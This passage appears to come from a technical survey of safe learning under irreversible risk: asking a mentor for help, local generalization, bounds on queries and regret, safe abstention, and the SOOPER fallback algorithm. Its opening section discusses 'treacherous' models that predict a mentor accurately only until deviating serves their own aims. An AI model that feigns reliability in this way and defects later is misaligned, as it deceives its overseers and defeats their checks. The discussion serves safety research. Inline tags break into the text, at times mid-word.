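The title of Cohen's post refers to a problem with selecting models for their accuracy. A selected model might have aims of its own and predict the mentor correctly only until a false prediction would serve those aims. Participants in the discussion called such models treacherous. While the true policy is in the set, a treacherous model cannot make the imitator more likely than the mentor to take any action. It can only disagree with the other models, which leads the imitator to query the mentor.

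Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked how many queries this would take. If each wrong model errs only once, and each at a different time, the imitator may need a separate query to eliminate each one. Cohen agreed and said the proven bound was even worse. But Cohen expected most wrong models to fail early and in large groups, so that only competent treacherous models would need separate queries. The number of these models depends on their total probability relative to that of the true model.

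The remaining disagreement was about description length. Christiano would not be surprised if an honest model of the mentor took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one, in models a trillion bits long. There could then be about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, treacherous models at least as simple as the honest one, and no mentor could answer that many questions. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, because a treacherous one has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler to specify than the whole. For example, a short program may search for a longer one and then run it.

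Kosoy sketched a remedy for the case where the mentor always chooses between two actions in a predictable way. Suppose that treacherous models have a total prior probability of at most $\varepsilon$ and the true model has a prior probability of at least $\delta$. The learner first discards every model with a prior probability below $\delta$. It then acts only when the remaining models that favour one action outweigh those that favour the other by more than $\varepsilon$, so that treacherous models cannot have determined the choice. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Christiano accepted that this settled the number of queries in the simple case, but thought that $\varepsilon/\delta$, on which the number depends, might be $2^{100}$ or more.

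Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, doubted that the imitator resembled real machine learning. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, produces one network rather than a ranked set of alternatives that can disagree. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, in which case they would make the same mistakes and those mistakes would not prompt a query.

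## 2024 to 2026: bounds on mistakes and queries without Bayesian inference

An agent that asks for help when its models disagree needs a prior that contains the truth and enough computing power to update it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proposed an agent that instead asks when its situation is too far from any in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. This agent needs no world-models and, unlike the agents of Kosoy and of Maillard and colleagues, can handle infinitely many states.

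The 2024 paper dealt only with safety. It left open whether an agent with a single life, in a world with traps, could also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. In February 2025 the team, joined by Juan Liévano-Karim, showed that it could, in a paper first called *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*. The final version, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, appeared in a journal in 2026.

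### Payoffs that multiply

The agent acts for $T$ steps. At each step it observes a state $s_t$ and either chooses an action $a_t$ itself or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is therefore the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

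With a payoff of 0.999 at every step, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Multiplying the payoffs gives the correct chance of survival even if the dangers at different steps are related, because each payoff is conditional on survival up to that point.

The agent never sees these payoffs, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely never learns whether the chance of a crash was 1% or 50%. The agent learns only from queries, so its behaviour cannot depend on the payoffs, and a guarantee that holds for one payoff function holds at the same time for every other that meets the same assumptions. This is useful when reward is added to the problem.

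In the 2024 paper, regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. If the mentor survives with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, regret is 0.02. This measure is uninformative when the mentor is almost sure to fail, because then no agent can do much worse. The later paper instead compares the natural logarithms of the two chances. If the mentor's chance is one in a million and the agent's is one in a billion, the difference is negligible, but the difference in logarithms is 6.9. A third measure adds up the payoffs the agent loses, which Plaut and colleagues interpret as the total irreversible damage. The algorithm has similar bounds for all three.

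### Why the total risk has to vanish

Most work in learning theory aims only for sublinear regret, where the average loss per step goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. This standard is far too lenient when a single mistake can be unrecoverable. Suppose an agent's risk of such a mistake is $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each step, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. Over a million steps, the risk is one in a thousand per step, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-1000}$. For the total risk to approach zero, the risk per step has to shrink faster than $1/T$. With a risk per step of $1/T^{1.5}$, or one in a billion, the total over a million steps is only 0.1%.

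Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the horizon grows. An agent that has to last a billion steps can have a lower total risk than one that has to last a thousand, because it is more careful from the first step. Within each run, the total still cannot fall if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The designer therefore has to tell the agent its horizon. Plaut and colleagues write that a standard doubling trick removes this requirement. The agent plans for a short block of time, then for one twice as long, and so on. This works for sublinear regret, but the total risk does not vanish, because the first block's risk stays the same however long the agent runs. With the rate they prove for one-dimensional states, each block's bound is about 84% of the one before, so the bounds sum to roughly 6.3 times the first. A designer who doesn't know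 the horizon can still keep the total small by making the first block long.

### Learning from similar states

Asking alone is not enough. If the same state never comes up twice, a query about one state is useful only if it says something about others. The agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, there is a number $L$ such that for all states $s$ and $s'$,

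$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The left side is the difference between taking the action the mentor would take in the present state and taking the one the mentor would take in another state. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two states. So an action that the mentor chose in a very similar state is almost as safe as the action the mentor would take in the present state.

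A state is a list of $n$ numbers that can describe anything about the agent's situation. In a medical example from Plaut and colleagues, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only the size would violate the assumption, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart.

Without some assumption of this kind, the agent can fail even with a very simple mentor. Suppose that states are random numbers between 0 and 1 and that any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The mentor always takes the same action except in one hidden interval of width $10^{-7}$. Over $10^8$ steps, about ten states fall in that interval. An agent that makes a million queries has at most a 10% chance of asking about one of them, so it will probably take the usual action there and die. Local generalization with $L=1$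 rules this out because the usual action is right just outside the interval. Taking it inside the interval then carries a risk of at most one in 20 million, so ten such mistakes are almost harmless.

### A mentor too complicated to learn from

The 2024 paper's main negative result is that local generalization is not enough either. For any agent whose number of queries is sublinear in $T$, worst-case expected regret goes to 1, so in some cases the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent is almost certain to cause it. This holds even if states are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of states in advance.

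To prove it, Plaut and colleagues divide the interval into $f$ equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action has a payoff of 1. In a section with midpoint $m$, the wrong action has a payoff of

$$1-L\left(\frac{1}{2f}-|m-s|\right).$$

In each section, the wrong action is harmless at the edges and most dangerous in the middle. Because both actions are safe at each boundary, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor knows the right action in every section, but a query reveals it for one section and gives no information about the others.

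If $T=10^8$, $L=1$ and there are a million sections, an agent that makes 10,000 queries leaves at least 99% of the sections unqueried. In those sections it can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of one in four million, but the agent makes about 50 million of them, so its chance of survival is about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. With only 10,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With $10^8$ sections, the mistakes would be so mild that an agent that was wrong at every step, always at the most dangerous point, would still survive with a probability of about 61%. Plaut and colleagues use the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of steps, which gives the million sections in the example.

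### Policies simple enough to learn

The mentor in this construction makes up to a million unrelated choices, and the number grows with the horizon. The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class $\Pi$ that is not too rich. Learning theory has two standard measures of richness, which are easiest to state when there are only two actions.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, a class might contain all policies that brake below some distance from an obstacle and accelerate above it. At any one distance, some of these policies brake and others accelerate. But no policy accelerates at the shorter of two distances and brakes at the longer, so this class has VC dimension 1. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

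The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each state after seeing how the learner behaves. It is at most 3 for a list of ten policies, because a learner that goes with the majority eliminates at least half of the remaining policies with each mistake. It is infinite for the braking policies, because the adversary can keep presenting a distance between the largest known braking distance and the smallest known accelerating distance, and declare the learner wrong each time.

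Such an adversary needs to choose states with unlimited precision. In the smoothed setting, it chooses only a probability distribution over states. That distribution may not give any set of states more than $1/\sigma$ times the set's probability under a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution. With $\sigma=0.01$ and a uniform baseline, the adversary has at most a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a gap that covers a millionth of the range. The adversary soon becomes unable to exploit the learner's remaining uncertainty.

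The agent can avoid catastrophe if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the states are smoothed. The same conditions make learning possible in ordinary online learning, where the learner's actions have no lasting effects. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a class that is learnable without catastrophic risk remains learnable when mistakes can be catastrophic, provided the agent has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar states.

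The dangerous problem is easier than the ordinary one in at least one respect. For one-dimensional states and a mentor whose choice changes only a limited number of times along the line, the 2024 paper gives an agent that succeeds even when an adversary picks the states. The agent divides the line into short buckets, asks the mentor once in each, and repeats that answer for the rest of the bucket. After using a bucket a set number of times, it splits the bucket in half and makes sure it has an answer for each half, so an adversary that keeps choosing states near a point where the mentor's choice changes does less and less damage.

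The constants in this result are small. For $T=10^8$, $L=1$, a range of length 1 and a single switching point, an agent that starts with a million buckets makes at most five million queries and adds at most 0.04% to the mentor's risk. The braking policies are therefore learnable in this setting, although an adversary can defeat any learner of them in the ordinary setting. Plaut and colleagues do not know whether every class with finite VC dimension is also learnable in this setting.

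### When the agent asks

The general algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar states. At each step:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. Among the unfamiliar states it has asked about before, the agent considers only those where the mentor took the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If that distance is greater than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or if there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the state with the answer.
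4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action. With a fixed probability it also asks the mentor, so that the learner gets an example to learn from.

The agent has to look for a nearby state in which the mentor took the same action, because a nearby state in which the mentor braked is no evidence that accelerating is safe. Suppose the mentor accelerates only when an obstacle is more than 30.02 metres away, and the agent has seen the mentor accelerate at 30.05 metres. At 30 metres, the learner proposes accelerating. If the threshold is 10 cm, the agent accelerates. This is a mistake, but a mild one, because the mentor thought accelerating was safe when the car was 5 cm farther away.

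In one concrete version, the learner keeps a weight for every policy on a finite list that approximates the class. Whenever an example shows that a policy would have chosen wrongly, the learner divides that policy's weight by $e$, about 2.7. It proposes each action with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the policies that would choose it. For more than two actions, the designer can run a separate copy of the learner for each action to predict whether the mentor would take that action. The bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

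In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has no stored examples at the fork, so it asks the mentor. A mentor who knows the way to Heaven takes the agent there, so one query is enough.

### Few mistakes from few examples

The proof in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* consists of three reductions. Each converts an algorithm for one problem into a solution to a harder one.

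The starting point is a learner that sees the right answer after every step. The first reduction lets it see only about $k$ answers in $T$ steps. The agent asks with probability $k/T$ at each step, and the learner ignores all the other steps. Because the agent picks these steps at random, they are a fair sample, and each represents $T/k$ steps. If the original learner makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ steps, the new one makes on average at most

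$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

mistakes in $T$ steps. For a mentor who follows one of ten known policies, $R(k)$ is 3 however long the learner runs. With $T=10^8$ and $k=10^6$, the bound is 300 mistakes.

The assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to the class matters here because it means that some policy makes no mistakes. The usual regret bounds of online learning do not require this assumption and grow like $\sqrt{k}$, which would allow about 100,000 mistakes in the same example. With finite VC dimension $d$ and smoothed states, Plaut and colleagues get a bound on $R(k)$ of the order of $d\log k+1/\sigma$, which grows much more slowly.

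### Little danger from few mistakes

The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states. When the agent acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action in some state at most $\varepsilon$ away. By local generalization, the agent's action is therefore at most $L\varepsilon$ more dangerous than the mentor's. If the learner makes at most $R$ mistakes on average, the total added risk is at most

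$$L\,\varepsilon\,R .$$

A smaller threshold makes mistakes less harmful but leads to more queries. Some queries occur in unfamiliar states where the learner's proposal was correct. Any two such states with the same action must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise the earlier one would have made the later one familiar. A bounded space has room for only about $(D/\varepsilon)^n$ points that far apart, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two states, which limits the number of these queries for each action. Unfamiliar states where the proposal was wrong add at most $R$ queries.

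Plaut and colleagues set

$$k=T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},\qquad \varepsilon=T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}} .$$

In one dimension with $T=10^8$, this means a million random queries and a threshold of 0.0001. For the mentor with ten possible policies and $L=1$, the total added risk is at most 300 × 0.0001, or 3%. With the 100,000 mistakes that the usual bounds allow, the limit would be 10, which guarantees nothing. If the states lie between 0 and 1 and there are two actions, the check for unfamiliar states adds about 20,000 queries, so most of the queries serve to train the learner.

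The 2024 algorithm had the same structure but different settings. In one dimension, its rates correspond to 4.6 million queries and a risk factor of 0.002, compared with a million queries and a risk factor of 0.01 for the later rates.

### High reward from little danger

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so it is surprising that the third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The reduction applies to a Markov decision process that may contain traps, and regret now means how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor, measured from the start.

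The safety guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so an agent that meets it without seeing the payoffs has to behave very much like its mentor. An agent that always does nothing does not meet it, because doing nothing is dangerous under some of these payoff functions.

To make this precise, Plaut and colleagues write $s^m_t$ for the states the mentor would have reached alone and $r$ for the reward, and split regret into two parts:

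$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{being in worse states}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{taking worse actions}} .$$

The loss from worse actions is small, because the agent rarely departs from the mentor's choice and loses at most 1 each time. The loss from worse states is harder to bound, since one wrong step can affect the rest of the agent's life. The argument goes as follows:

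1. Choose any set of states for each step, and let the payoff at that step be the probability that the next state falls in the chosen set. This has nothing to do with catastrophe, but it is a legitimate payoff function if the transitions satisfy local generalization.
2. The agent's behaviour does not depend on the payoffs, so its guarantee applies to this function too. Let $R_{\text{safe}}$ be the bound on total lost payoff. Added up over the whole run, the mentor's actions are then at most $R_{\text{safe}}$ more likely than the agent's to lead into the chosen sets.
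3. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and the difference between the places they are likely to be in grows only through such differences in their actions. At every step, the probability of any set of states therefore differs between them by at most $R_{\text{safe}}$.
4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses at most $R_{\text{safe}}$ per step by being in worse states, and at most $T R_{\text{safe}}$ in all.

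The total risk therefore has to vanish. If $R_{\text{safe}}$ stayed constant, $T R_{\text{safe}}$ would grow in proportion to time, and the agent would lose a fixed share of the reward. In the example of the ten policies, where the bound is 0.03, the agent loses at most 3% of the maximum reward through worse states, plus at most 300 units out of 100 million through worse actions.

Combining the three reductions gives the main theorem. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and the states are smoothed, regret is at most of the order of

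$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\Big),$$

and the expected number of queries is at most of the order of

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d+\frac1\sigma+\mathbb{E}\big[D^n\big]\Big).$$

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the same bounds hold without the terms in $1/\sigma$, even when an adversary chooses the exact states. Both bounds are sublinear, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the fraction of steps on which it makes a query goes to zero. According to Plaut and colleagues, this was the first such guarantee for environments that have both traps and infinitely many states.

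The smoothness condition is more restrictive here than in ordinary online learning because it applies to the environment's transitions. If an action always leads to one state, the baseline distribution must give that state a probability of at least $\sigma$, so there can be at most $1/\sigma$ such states. A deterministic environment with infinitely many states generally fails this condition, and the designer then needs a class with finite Littlestone dimension.

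### How the bounds grow with dimension

The exponent depends on $n$, the number of dimensions in the description of a state. The table shows the rates for $T=10^8$, without constants and logarithms. The share of steps with random queries and the factor in the regret per step are both $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

| Dimensions | Threshold for an unfamiliar state | Share of steps with random queries, and regret factor | Horizon needed for a factor of 0.01 |
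|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.43 | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.91 | $10^{404}$ |

In one dimension, the agent makes about a million queries, and its regret factor is 0.01. In ten dimensions, it asks on about 43% of steps, and its regret factor is 0.43. An agent whose input was a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels would be working in 1,024 dimensions and would ask on 99% of steps.

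The reason is that covering a space takes far more examples when it has more dimensions. If the agent needs an example within about 0.1 of every state, ten are enough for a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube needs about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly improve the bounds, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with queries.

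The factors left out of the table are also large. For $d=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the factor $d\log T+1/\sigma$ is about 19, which raises the table's one-dimensional value from 0.01 to 0.19 before any other constants are included.

Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same poor exponent in 2012, for infinitely many states and no mentor, under the assumption that the agent can recover from every mistake. The exponent is therefore not due to traps, and adding a mentor makes up for dropping that assumption without changing the rate.

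### A fixed mentor from a known class

The theorems assume that the mentor has a fixed policy that gives one action for each state. Real mentors sometimes choose differently in the same situation, for example when they are tired or have changed their minds. The travel agent in the 2021 imitation experiment, who recommends restaurants with certain probabilities, would not satisfy this assumption either. The learning agent must also observe the full state, because otherwise two situations that look the same to it may call for different actions.

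The agent must also know the class of possible policies, and the mentor's policy must belong to it. This resembles the Bayesian requirement that the truth be among the agent's models, but the class can be infinite and needs no prior. A small class would allow an easier method. With ten policies, for example, the agent could ask the mentor whenever the policies not yet ruled out called for different actions, and it would need at most nine queries.

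The advantage appears when the policy class is very large. Christiano's objection to Cohen's imitator was that $2^{100}$ wrong models might each require a separate query. A class of $2^{100}$ policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 100. By the theorem, in one dimension with $L=1$ and $T=10^{16}$, an agent can keep its added risk below 1% with about $10^{12}$ random queries, or one step in 10,000. Local generalization makes any single mistake nearly harmless, so the agent doesn't have to eliminate every wrong policy. A treacherous policy could still do damage if the agent's measure of similarity were wrong.

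No computer could track $2^{100}$ policies individually, however, and the approximating lists are long even for simple classes. For $T=10^8$, the list may need up to four billion policies when the VC dimension is 1, and about $10^{19}$ when it is 2. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason.

### A reliable sense of what is unfamiliar

The agent only has to compute the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant example, without knowing $L$ or how the encoding represents a state. Plaut and colleagues consider this easier than constructing a good encoding. But the distances must be exactly those for which local generalization holds, and they concede that computing them amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut adds that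 such detection has been studied less in agents, where the greatest safety risks arise, than in tasks like classifying images.

The guarantee can fail if the distances are wrong. If the agent's encoding leaves out whether a road is icy, the agent may store an example of the mentor taking a bend at 80 km/h on a dry road and treat the same bend as familiar when it is icy. It then doesn't ask the mentor for help, and nothing limits the harm from its mistake.

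The agent can run without knowing $L$, but the designer needs a rough idea of its size to know how safe the agent is, because the bound on added risk is proportional to $L$. In a world where a small change of state makes the mentor's earlier action very dangerous, $L$ might be 100. The limit of 3% for the ten policies would then become 300%, and the designer would need a much longer horizon, with a smaller threshold, to get a meaningful bound.

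### As good as the mentor

All these bounds compare the agent with its mentor, who need not be optimal. If the mentor takes a bad route every day, the agent may do so forever and have no regret, and it may also be reckless if the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application if no such mentor exists.

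Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor, but the mentor may have to take over halfway through an unfamiliar plan. The third reduction shows that the agent here is about as likely as the mentor, at every step, to be in any given kind of state, so it seldom asks for help in situations the mentor would not have reached alone.

The agent also learns nothing from its own experience, only from what the mentor does. People can learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who is more careful with food after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't capture this kind of learning, which would be especially useful when no mentor is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies that case.

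## 2025 and 2026: learning with a safe fallback and no mentor

A good mentor is expensive, and as the number of deployed AI systems grows, people may not be able to supervise each one. Even where help is coming, an agent may have to act safely until it arrives. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut study what an agent can learn without a mentor. An agent without outside information can only guess in the Heaven or Hell problem, so they replace the mentor with a safe fallback, an action that people know in advance does no irreparable harm.

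### Committing or abstaining

The agent already has a policy for its task, which works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere. At each of $T$ steps, it observes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and either commits to the policy's action or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while committing gives a reward $r(x)$ that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Liaw and Plaut set only an upper limit because a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit.

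The inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, whatever the agent does, so this model has no traps. An error is irreparable if it loses more reward than the agent can regain in the time it has. The agent sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than if it had made the better choice, committing or abstaining, at each step.

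The origin, where all $n$ numbers are 0, stands for a fully familiar input, and committing there gives a positive reward. Elsewhere the reward changes at a bounded rate:

$$|r(x)-r(x')|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The distance from the origin therefore limits how much the agent can lose by committing. If $L=1$, an agent that commits at a distance of 5 will lose less than 5, and it knows this before trying anything there.

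Most earlier work on safe fallbacks assumed that the harm done in one step is bounded, and that the fallback keeps harm below the permitted level by a known margin. If the margin is 0.1 and a risky action adds at most 1 to the harm, the agent can take the risky action on one step in ten. If harm is unbounded, no fixed rate of risk-taking is guaranteed to keep it within the permitted level.

### One careless commitment

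Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can be infinitely costly. Take any distribution of inputs whose average distance from the origin is infinite, and let $r(x)=1-L\lVert x\rVert$. Abstaining would give 0, so an agent that always commits on the first step has an expected regret of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\lVert x_1\rVert-1\big]=\infty .$$

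Later steps cannot reduce this, since regret is never negative at any step.

One example is the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with much heavier tails. Half its values lie within 1 of the origin, so with $L=1$ the first commitment causes no loss half the time. But about one value in 1,600 lies more than 1,000 away. Inputs ten times as far away are only about ten times as rare, and they cause about ten times as much loss. Distances from 10 to 100 therefore add roughly 1.5 units to the expected loss, and distances from 100 to 1,000 add about as much again. Every further tenfold range does the same, so the expected loss is infinite.

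With little change, the proof also applies to an agent that abstains a fixed number of times before committing, or that commits with a fixed probability. To avoid the result, an agent has to assess how unfamiliar the input is before it decides whether to commit.

### When every input is unfamiliar

Caution cannot help an agent that has nowhere safe to learn. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, so that longer runs have stranger inputs. Committing always gives 1 in one possible world and $1-L\lVert x\rVert$ in the other, which is $1-LT$ for these inputs. In both worlds, committing gives 1 at the origin and its payoff respects the limit $L$.

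Let $p$ be the probability that the agent ever commits. Until it does, it observes the same things in both worlds, so $p$ is the same in both. In the bad world its expected regret is at least $p(LT-1)$, because one commitment costs that much. In the good world it is at least $(1-p)T$, because an agent that never commits misses a reward of 1 at every step. The average of the two regrets is therefore at least

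$$\tfrac12\big[p(LT-1)+(1-p)T\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\min(LT-1,\;T).$$

The inequality holds because a weighted average is never below its smaller term. The published proof ends with a weaker inequality, whose right side can be zero. With $T=1000$ and $L=1$, every agent has expected regret of at least 499.5 in one of the worlds, or about half a unit per step.

This argument works only if the distance grows with the horizon. A loss of 999 ruins a run of a thousand steps but hardly matters in a run of a billion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a given horizon, whereas the loss from a trap keeps growing as long as the agent runs.

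### A region where mistakes are affordable

Their algorithm draws a ball around the origin with radius $\ln T$, the trusted region, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$, and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each. It commits in a bin unless

$$\text{average reward}+\text{margin for error}+L\sqrt n\,w\;<\;0 .$$

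The margin of error shrinks as the agent collects rewards from the bin. The last term allows for differences between inputs in the same bin.

Inside the region, the agent is optimistic and keeps committing until the evidence rules out a positive reward. It is cautious only in choosing the region. For $T=500{,}000$, $L=1$ and one-dimensional inputs, the region extends to a distance of 13 and contains about 2,100 bins. A single commitment can lose no more than about 13. The agent identifies the worst bins fastest. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it may need some 440 commitments to give up on a bin where the average reward is −1, but no more than six where it is −9.

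Let $\bar\nu(R)$ be the probability that an input lies at least $R$ from the origin. Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret per step is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}}\,(L+\sigma^2)\;+\;\bar\nu(\ln T),$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region. Narrower bins reduce the loss in places where the reward is only slightly negative, which the agent may never rule out, but they also give it more bins to test. The chosen width balances the two. The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside the region.

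For any fixed distribution, both terms go to zero as $T$ grows, but perhaps slowly. With Cauchy inputs, about 5% fall outside the region when $T=500{,}000$, and over 2% when $T$ is a trillion. The first term depends heavily on dimension. Ignoring constants, it drops below 1 after about 24 million steps in one dimension and about $10^{390}$ in ten.

The simulations used one-dimensional inputs and horizons of up to 500,000 steps, with ten runs for each setting. Liaw and Plaut compared their agent with one that always commits, one that always abstains, and a standard bandit algorithm that explores without caution. When committing always gave a reward of 1, both learning algorithms did well. When the reward for committing was $1-|x|$ and the inputs were normally distributed with a variance of 5, the standard algorithm still did well because dangerous inputs were rare.

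With Cauchy inputs and the same reward, the standard algorithm did very badly, while the cautious agent learned where to commit. The farthest of 500,000 Cauchy inputs typically lies about 460,000 from the origin, so committing on that input alone loses nearly as much reward as a run would collect by earning 1 on every step. Always abstaining avoids this loss but forgoes the reward from inputs near the origin, which averages about 0.28 per step. The comparison included no other cautious algorithm because Liaw and Plaut found none that suited the problem.

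The agent has to know $L$, the noise level and the horizon. It also makes little use of what it learns, since it doesn't use rewards from one bin to estimate rewards in the next and never enlarges the region after good results. Liaw and Plaut suggest adding both abilities as improvements.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

In many tasks the safe fallback is a policy rather than a single action. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "prior policy" that is safe but performs poorly, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, works in a constrained decision process with a cost budget of $d$ per episode.

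Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, SOOPER checks whether it could still afford to hand over to the prior policy afterwards:

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}c_k\;+\;\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d .$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. It includes a penalty for every step where the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. If the inequality fails, SOOPER switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

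Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and it expects a further discounted cost of 2 from an action and everything after it. If the penalty for uncertainty is 0.5, the total is 8.5 and the agent takes the action. If the penalty is 2.5, the total is 10.5 and the agent switches to the safe fallback. The penalty shrinks with more data, so the agent may take the same action in a later episode.

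The safety proof works by induction: the prior policy is within budget from the start, and each action that passes the check leaves enough budget to switch to the prior policy at the next step. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER satisfies the constraint in every episode. However, the constraint limits average cost, so an agent can satisfy it and still crash occasionally. For example, a 1 in 200 chance of a crash with a cost of 1,000 uses only half of a budget of 10. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states to future work.

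To improve on the prior policy, SOOPER trains the agent in its learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends where the agent would switch to the prior policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. The agent so learns to avoid the switch when it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states makes the cost estimates less pessimistic, so more policies pass the check.

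Over $N$ episodes, the regret by comparison with the best policy that satisfies the constraint is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N .$$

The quantity $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent can learn about the dynamics from that many observations. The bound is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for all rough ones. The bound covers performance during learning as well as the final policy, whereas several earlier methods explored first, ignoring reward, and had guarantees only for the final policy.

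Like the mentor discussed in earlier sections, the prior policy may have to take over halfway through an unfamiliar plan. SOOPER handles this by estimating the cost the prior policy would incur from the agent's current state. But the theorems assume that, from every state, the prior policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would, so it must be a good fallback even in states it would never have reached itself. The theorems also require limits on how complicated the dynamics can be, and the agent is reset after each episode. Learning from a single life without resets remains an open problem for this method.

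In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies on altered dynamics and then let each algorithm learn in the true environment. SOOPER stayed within the constraint throughout training on all five tasks, and it matched or outperformed every rival that also stayed within it. SOOPER also met the constraint when the researchers disturbed its actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, and when it had to balance a pole using 64 × 64-pixel images.

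SOOPER then trained on a real remote-controlled car that made 60 decisions a second and had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, it stayed within the constraint and ended with roughly twice the reward of its prior policy. In a further test, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

Another experiment compared the prior policy with braking as a fallback. The task was to reach a goal half the size of the one used in training. An agent that braked whenever it detected danger satisfied the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that learned the task from scratch failed to master it in 200 episodes with either fallback. A prior policy can therefore be a useful starting point for learning as well as a way to keep the agent safe.

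### Learning which action is cautious

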